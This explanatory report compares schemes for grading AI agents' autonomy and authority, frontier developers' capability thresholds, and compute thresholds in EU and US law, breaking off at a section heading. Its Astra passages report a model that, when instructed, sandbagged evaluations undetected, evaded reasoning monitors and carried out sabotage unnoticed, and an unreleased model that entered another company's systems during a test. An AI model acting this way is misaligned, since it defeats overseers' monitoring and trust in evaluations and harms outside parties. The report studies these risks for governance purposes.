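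AWS defines agency and autonomy separately but combines them in a single scale. Agents in Scope 2, unlike those in Scope 1, can change things, but only with approval. Scope 3 removes the approval, and Scope 4 lets the agent start work by itself. An agent that starts by itself but can only read has no obvious place on this scale. Such agents are in use. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found a group that automatically checked the health of computer systems. Its model Claude rated them 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Scope 4 would subject these agents to the heaviest controls, while Scope 1 assumes that a person starts each task. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes extending the matrix to several dimensions.

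### The purchasing assistant under both schemes

Neither scheme's authors classify a purchasing assistant, but their definitions suggest the following grades.

| Version of the assistant | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a $500 limit | Level 4 | Scope 3 up to $500, Scope 2 above it |
| The limit rises to $50,000 | Level 4 | Scope 3 up to $50,000, Scope 2 above it |
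| It also reorders supplies unprompted when stock runs low | Level 4 | Scope 4 |
| It can only recommend suppliers | Any level, depending on how it works with the user | Scope 1 |

The manager's approval matters in both schemes, and both place the original assistant one step below the top. AWS moves the assistant to another scope when it loses its ordering tool or begins to act unprompted. But neither change necessarily affects its grade under the user-role scheme, because the manager's role may stay the same.

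Neither scheme accounts for the higher spending limit, although a single wrong order could now cost a hundred times as much. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, suggests a way to include such limits. He sketches six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. His example of Level 3 is an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000 and passes larger ones to a person. But he thinks the level alone is not enough to determine the controls, so he proposes choosing them by level and type of action together. An agent that handles money would need approval for each transaction at Level 1, limits on batches of transactions at Level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at Level 3.

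Reavis also asks whether one system should have only one level, since it might belong at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. The purchasing assistant already has this problem, because AWS's definitions put its small orders in Scope 3 and its large orders in Scope 2. A company that recorded only Scope 2 would omit the monitoring and the off switch that the small orders need, and one that recorded only Scope 3 might omit the approval process for the large orders.

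### Recording authority action by action

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, published in May 2026, avoids this problem by listing an agent's permissions individually. Authority here means an agent's permissions, such as those to read data, change records, send messages or make payments. Each profile covers one deployment, so a company that uses the same agent in two workflows needs two profiles. The last column of the table shows what a company might write for the purchasing assistant.

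| Section | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, tasks in and out of scope, reasons to involve a person, named owner | Orders office equipment but never signs service contracts; the head of purchasing is the owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, jurisdictions | Uses supplier catalogues and the ordering system in one country |
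| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint and an approver for each consequential one | May order up to $500; needs a manager's approval above that; may not add suppliers |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing each limit, plus logs and ways to stop the agent | The payment system rejects any unapproved order above $500 |
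| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Risk tier, tests to pass before release, evidence needed for more authority | Must pass tests with misleading price lists; the limit can rise only after further tests |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live performance, failures and their causes, every important change | Reports wrong orders and unusual spending |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates, events that require a new approval | The owner and a risk officer sign; a new tool triggers a review |

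A company completes the profile in three phases. Before building anything, it fills in the first three sections and plans the controls and tests. It then implements the controls, runs the tests, starts monitoring and collects the signatures. Once the agent is live, the company revises the profile based on what it learns, and giving the agent more authority requires new evidence and new approvals.

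Every limit in section C must have a technical means of enforcement in section D. An instruction in the assistant's prompt to stay below $500 would not be enough, since the model might not follow it. Writing down how a limit is enforced can also show that it is badly designed. If the payment system checks only individual orders, the assistant could buy $5,000 worth of chairs in eleven small orders. The World Economic Forum recommends overall spending caps mainly to control the cost of running the agent, but they would also close this gap.

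The profile also has a rule for agents that call on other agents. An agent doing work for another may use only the permissions that both of them have:

effective authority = caller's authority ∩ own authority

The purchasing assistant therefore can't get around its limit by passing an order to a finance agent that is allowed to spend $5,000. But the World Economic Forum leaves the risk tiers and thresholds to each organisation, so two companies can complete every section of the profile and still give identical agents very different limits. It developed the profile through workshops and interviews with practitioners, and describes the model as an early contribution that will need revision.

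### Singapore's limits on actions and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives organisations a way to choose such limits. IMDA last updated the current version, 1.5, on 5 June 2026. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

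IMDA calls the range of actions an agent can take its "action-space", which depends on which systems the agent's tools can reach and whether it can change data there or only read it. Autonomy depends on whether the agent's instructions prescribe a fixed procedure or leave the method open, and on how closely people are involved. The framework has four levels of human involvement, for which it cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. People approve every action at the first level, significant steps at the second, and only critical steps at the third. At the fourth, they only observe. The purchasing assistant belongs at the third level because one example of a critical step is a payment above a set amount.

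A wider range of actions mainly increases the harm that a failure could cause, especially if the actions are irreversible, while greater autonomy mainly makes a failure more likely because the agent is less predictable. Access to outside systems does both, since the agent can leak data to them and attackers can use them to reach the agent.

An organisation can then limit each property separately. It can narrow the range of actions by removing tools the agent doesn't need or making its access read-only, and reduce autonomy by giving the agent a fixed procedure to follow. It can also run the agent in an isolated environment and prepare a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, and advises as a rule of thumb that people not give an agent permissions they do not have themselves.

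The framework does not specify which controls go with which level, but its case studies show how companies decide. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The company scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would cause, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

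Dayos has in effect given one agent three levels of autonomy. This is more precise than a single grade, but each request has to reach the right tier, and the agent reads the requests and judges how urgent and complex they are. The tiers can also be hard to tell apart. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" are in the highest, although giving someone access often means changing their permissions. If the agent mistakes a permission modification for an access request, it may carry out a sensitive change that no engineer has seen.

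An overall grade is still useful for deciding how closely to examine an agent. The pharmaceutical company MSD grades its agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the top may need an architecture review and testing. A company could use such a grade to choose the type of review, then set limits for each action during that review.

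### When approval becomes a formality

All of these schemes assume that an approval step gives a person real control. If the manager approves every large order without reading it, the purchasing assistant is unsupervised in practice, but its grade stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for Level 4. It also points out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task is about as risky as one that needs none.

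People appear to be involved in most of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls through its API had some human involvement and that only 0.8% were irreversible. But people were involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. Claude made these estimates from limited information about each system, and they don't show whether the people involved were paying attention.

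Later figures suggest that many people do not. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so a test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software website, reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Even early in a session, people blocked only about 17%, and fatigue lowered that to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

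Part of the reason may be that the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effect clear. One request, to run a setup script, looked harmless, but approving it also approved whatever code the script contained. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approvals fail overall.

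People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its proposed plans but only about 3% of its individual requests. Reavis's scheme places approval of each action at Level 1 and approval of a whole plan at Level 2, assuming that approving each action gives people more control. If users read plans but approve individual requests without reading them, approving plans may give them more control. The comparison isn't conclusive, since users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger.

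Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than new users, but they interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring suits programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit. It would suit the purchasing assistant less well, because a manager who notices a bad order after payment may not get the money back.

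Anthropic has responded by making automated review the default on several of its plans. The company benefits when its agent works longer without stopping. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Despite these misses, automated review raises a problem for autonomy grades, because replacing a person's approval with a classifier would move an agent from Scope 2 to Scope 3 on the AWS matrix even if the classifier catches six times as many dangerous commands as the person did.

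Organisations can check whether human approval of an agent's actions is working. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change the actions and how long they take to decide. A manager who approves every order within two seconds is probably not reading them, but a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. The World Economic Forum suggests regular exercises using cases with known answers, which can show which explanation is right. For example, the company could add orders from a fictitious supplier to the manager's queue and count how many the manager approves.

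Asking for approval less often and explaining each request better also helps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and that tools should make clear what an action will do and whether it can be undone. Lowering the purchasing assistant's limit from $500 to $50 would send the manager many more requests, so the manager might review the largest orders less carefully even though the limit looks stricter.

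### Measuring autonomy continuously

In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose keeping categories but basing them on continuous measurements. Their three dimensions are who makes the decisions, how independently the system operates, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. An organisation would measure these throughout the system's life and change its oversight when a measurement crossed a threshold. For example, it would switch to checking samples once there were too many outputs for people to check individually.

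This approach directly addresses nominal approval because it measures what people do. Engin and Hand give the example of a medical system that officially only advises doctors. If the doctors almost never override it, the system has in effect gained the authority to decide, and safeguards designed for an adviser are no longer sufficient. A hospital could detect this by tracking how often doctors override the system, even though the software and its official role have not changed.

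Grading by autonomy and authority works less well for agents that are independent in some actions and supervised in others. One measure of autonomy that Engin and Hand suggest is the proportion of decisions a system makes without approval. Suppose one purchasing assistant chooses 99 delivery dates by itself and asks before making a large payment, while another makes the payment by itself and asks about the 99 dates. The first scores 99% for autonomy and the second scores 1%, but the second is more dangerous. The measure of decision-making authority would have to capture this difference by giving some decisions more weight than others, so the organisation would again need a list of actions and their consequences.

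The thresholds are also hard to set. If a manager rejects 2% of orders, the right response depends on how many orders deserved rejection. Engin and Hand acknowledge that reliable measures of their dimensions do not yet exist, but regard this as a matter of refinement and point to credit scoring, in which lenders adjust cut-offs as conditions change. Lenders, however, have thousands of cases to learn from and eventually find out which borrowers repaid. A company with one purchasing assistant may see a serious failure once in several years, or never. It would have to rely on planted test cases or pool its records with other companies.

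Moving thresholds can also leave developers unsure which rules apply to them. Engin and Hand recognise this danger and recommend that fixed categories set the minimum requirements, while measurements adjust the oversight within each category. The purchasing assistant could stay at Level 4, with a manager approving large orders. The company could then raise or lower the $500 limit according to how many planted bad orders the assistant placed and the manager approved.

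## Thresholds for dangerous model capabilities

A $500 limit restricts what the purchasing assistant can buy, but the model inside it may still be able to help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's network. Someone who steals the model or bypasses its refusals could use those capabilities without using the ordering system. Developers therefore classify their models separately from the agents that customers build with them. They set *capability thresholds*, levels of model capability at which stronger safeguards are required, and define most of them by the harm a model could help someone cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists at least 12 companies with safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and eight of the policies describe conditions for halting development.

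### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April and covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

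The table gives one threshold from each. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not yet know about.

| Company | Example of a threshold | What happens when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity: a model with tools can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
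| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon: a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them | Anthropic maintains its "ASL-3" protections or better: filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions only for trusted users, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security controls |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1: a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and releases the model only after reviewers accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

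OpenAI's High level has less drastic consequences. The company must protect the model against theft during development. If the model is rated High for weapons or cyberattacks, the company must also protect it against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale.

Words such as "significantly" and "sufficient" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. It pointed out that the threshold mentions automating hackers' work, but AI might make human hackers far more effective before it does that. The critique also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. OpenAI had a model above that threshold less than a year and a half after publishing the framework.

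Even a more precise threshold can be hard to apply. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for models that automate research is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If bigger computers and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. It now specifies that a model would not cross the threshold if AI sped up research but other causes slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

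The three companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic's list has four entries: known types of chemical and biological weapon, new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is for cyberattacks, whereas a model with exceptional hacking skill could reach OpenAI's highest level. The entry for misaligned AI is unusual because it depends partly on deployment. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. A company could therefore move a system across this threshold by giving it more access, without changing the model.

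Anthropic has also changed what its thresholds commit it to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy matched each capability level with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that can help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends stronger protections for the industry, which would probably require security that can defeat even well-staffed attackers. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to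 delay a model that could automate its research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or that all close competitors have strong safety measures.

Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk from future models is low, rather than setting a fixed list of controls for them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument through numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that they do as a limitation. A company can adapt an argument to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing a list, but an outsider can more easily check whether the company has installed a required filter than whether its argument is strong enough.

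Google sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level so that it can act before a model reaches that level. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If assessors decide the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when an early test turns out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could also do it to avoid a delay. In April, Google added "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

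If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may also count this as a reason why its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic gives this problem as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations.

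### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Tests rarely place a model exactly, so a company needs a rule for borderline cases. Precautionary classification means applying the stronger safeguards when the evidence cannot show that a model is below the threshold. In simplified form:

apply the stronger safeguards if measured capability + safety buffer ≥ threshold

Companies do not reduce capability to one number, but the same reasoning applies. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends buffers of this kind to keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a category. The paper reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The buffer should be larger where measurements are less reliable and where the possible harm is more severe, and a company should need stronger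 evidence to shrink it at higher levels.

As a precaution, Anthropic began in 2024 to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds for ordinary safeguards to suffice, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, but it could not rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary standard.

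OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and run code for its users. The company treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) later reported that the agent did "rate 'high'", without distinguishing between a model known to be dangerous and one that might be. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High for cybersecurity. Between August and November, its models' best score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76%.

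On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

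Many of those projects were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then the company had detectors that checked the model's internal activity at every step and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

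Besides Astra, a security breach also prompted these changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during a test of hacking skill, so safeguards that begin only when customers get access would have come too late.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to escape the browser's isolation and run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5%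 of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, as Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that its own tests support both ratings.

Because OpenAI acted on a suspicion, stronger controls were in place more than three weeks before it confirmed that Astra needed them. The case also exposed a gap in the framework, under which OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but had not specified them in advance. It therefore wrote the standard while developing the model, decided for itself that the model met it, and released the model 27 days after first announcing its concern. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises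 safeguards by stage, from isolation during research to protection against misuse after release.

Greater capability can also weaken the safeguards it triggers. One of the main protections that came with Astra's Critical rating is monitoring of the model's reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break rules without being instructed to.

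Precaution has drawbacks for users too. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the purchasing assistant ran on Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, a false alarm would stop it, perhaps halfway through an order. Companies may also start applying the same safeguards to every new model because none is clearly below the threshold. The threshold would then no longer distinguish between models, although the safeguards may still be worthwhile.

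A company can hold a model back without finding that it has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company may consider a pause even when none of its commitments requires one.

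### Compute thresholds in law

Companies can test a model's capabilities only once at least part of it exists. Legislators have mostly preferred to use the number of arithmetic operations in training, which a developer can calculate beforehand. These are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The law has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can support many products. It presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report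 serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider must supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. To do so it considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

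- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values in the network
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use
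- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Autonomy and access to tools are mainly properties of agents, so the Commission can consider some of what a capability tag or an autonomy level would record. But Annex XIII doesn't give these criteria weights or cut-offs, so a developer can't calculate whether the Commission will consider its model too autonomous in the way it can calculate whether training will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Access to tools is also hard to assess for a model as a whole, because it differs between deployments.

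US state laws set a higher figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A start-up could therefore train a model as powerful as a large company's but have fewer duties.

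California combines this compute threshold with the companies' own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for this law and for those in New York and the EU. The companies have since adapted their documents to the laws. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to California's law and the EU's code of practice.

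California law sets a lower bar for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that could help someone kill 100 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law but fall below OpenAI's High threshold.

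New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these (trained on their outputs) if the computation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, including its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also places duties, including audits, on large frontier developers.

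Bills before the US Congress would add federal triggers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets its trigger at 10^26 operations. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers would depend on evidence about what models can do, even if the government used compute to choose which models to look at first.

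### How training compute misplaces a model

A common approximation for the computation used in training a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would presume systemic risk. The second model would probably be somewhat better, but its dangers need not change at exactly 10^25 FLOP.

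A larger problem is that a model's capability can grow with little or no additional training. One way is to use more computation when the model runs. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 2,000 tokens. If it reasons for two million tokens before it answers, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise fail. The legal total doesn't change, because it covers only training. Caputo and colleagues observe that this kind of reasoning makes a model's final capabilities harder to predict from the resources used to train it.

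Distillation can put a capable model far below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU figure. The teacher then generates two trillion tokens of examples for a "student" with 10 billion parameters.

| Computation | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2% |
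| Having the teacher write the examples | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Both together | 1.32 × 10^24 | 13.2% |
| Both, plus training the teacher | 2.83 × 10^25 | 283% |

The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, count generating synthetic data toward the total. Even so, the student model reaches only about 13% of the threshold unless the teacher's own training also counts. The student may keep a particular dangerous skill even though it will not match the teacher at everything. New York's original definition explicitly covered distilled models, with a much lower cost threshold.

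Further training also adds more capability than the computation it uses would suggest. The EU and California both count this computation, but that helps only if it pushes the total over the threshold. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could receive another 10^24 FLOP of training on hacking problems, become much more dangerous and remain well below the EU's threshold. Small models that specialise in biology pose a similar problem, because the relation between size and general ability is little help in predicting one narrow skill.

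Connecting a model to tools requires no training, so the retailer's refund tool did not change the training compute of the model behind its assistant. A code debugger, a web browser and software that lets a model retry failed attempts don't change it either, but together they may turn a model that can describe an attack into an agent that can carry one out. Google therefore tests its models with such additions and with extra computation at run time, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a model with tools.

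A training-compute threshold can also over-classify models. A developer may use an inefficient method, or train a very large model for a harmless purpose such as translation, and exceed the threshold without producing a dangerous model. The right to contest a classification exists for such cases. Over time, better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models legislators meant to cover. As computation becomes cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models also exceed it.

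Still, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Some safeguards have to be in place that early. Caputo and colleagues recommend protecting a high-risk model's weights against theft from the beginning of its development, so an organisation can't wait for test results before deciding whether to protect them. They regard compute, data and design together as a reasonable basis for a first forecast, which testers can correct as training goes on.

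Compute is also harder to disguise than capability. Training leaves records of chips, electricity and spending, whereas a model like Astra can deliberately underperform in a test. Checking whether a model exceeds the compute threshold takes little work, so small developers far below it don't have to run elaborate evaluations to show that the rules don't apply to them.

These advantages make compute suitable as a first filter, provided that another check can correct its mistakes. A dangerous model below the threshold may get no attention, whereas a harmless one above it gets an unnecessary evaluation and its provider can object. The EU's approach is safer in this respect because the Commission can use Annex XIII to designate models that the threshold misses. California's law includes no such power for individual models, although a state agency must review the definitions each year and recommend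 changes. California's threshold is also ten times higher, so the teacher model above would be well over the EU's threshold but at only about a quarter of California's.

### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford meeting looked for a better basis for thresholds than compute or capability. A capability test measures what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well the safeguards work. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend that risk managers estimate both the likelihood and the severity of each harm wherever they can, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while a minor harm might be acceptable at 85% and unacceptable at 95%.

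Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because organisations already collect reports of attacks, and minor AI-assisted attacks on weak systems will probably come before major ones. Loss of control over an AI is much harder to quantify. For such risks, they recommend a set of representative scenarios, with the highest tier for the full scenario and lower tiers for harm that only partly matches it. They would base tiers on capability alone only as a last resort. On this view, the three companies' thresholds are a temporary solution, though they expect capability tests to remain the starting point for most assessments.

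The tiers would mean little unless the estimates were fairly accurate. A company that put the chance of a biological attack at 1% when the true figure was 5% would place its model in the wrong tier, even though its estimate looked precise. Few such attacks have occurred, so there is little data to check the estimate against. The experts recommended the safety buffers partly for this reason.

They also recommended that developers classify a system from forecasts before training, from tests during and after training, and again after release if its capabilities or the threats around it change. Developers would prepare safeguards for each tier in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI did not have a list of safeguards ready for the Critical level.

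Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect safeguards to tiers. Under a "risk budget", a company may choose any combination of safeguards that brings the estimated risk down to an acceptable level. If one filter makes misuse 10% less likely for $500,000 and another does the same for less, the company can use the cheaper one. This rewards companies for inventing better safeguards, but it works only if someone can measure how much each one helps. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might be preferable while measurement is poor and regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They suggest protection against the theft of model weights as one safeguard that could be required this way.

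Neither method helps if attackers can remove the safeguards. In that case, according to Caputo and colleagues, an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever protections its developer adds, and the developer should not deploy it. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the protections on their own computers. Google's framework is more permissive, allowing the open release of a model above a critical threshold if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

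## Legal categories that depend on purpose

A capability threshold applies to a model regardless of how customers use it, but the EU's AI Act classifies the systems that companies build on such models mainly by each system's purpose. A simple program that scores borrowers may therefore face strict requirements, while a powerful agent that orders office chairs faces hardly any.

The strictest category short of a ban is "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, use training data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the requirements).

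These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The rules for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already on the market when the relevant rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

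### Two routes into the high-risk category

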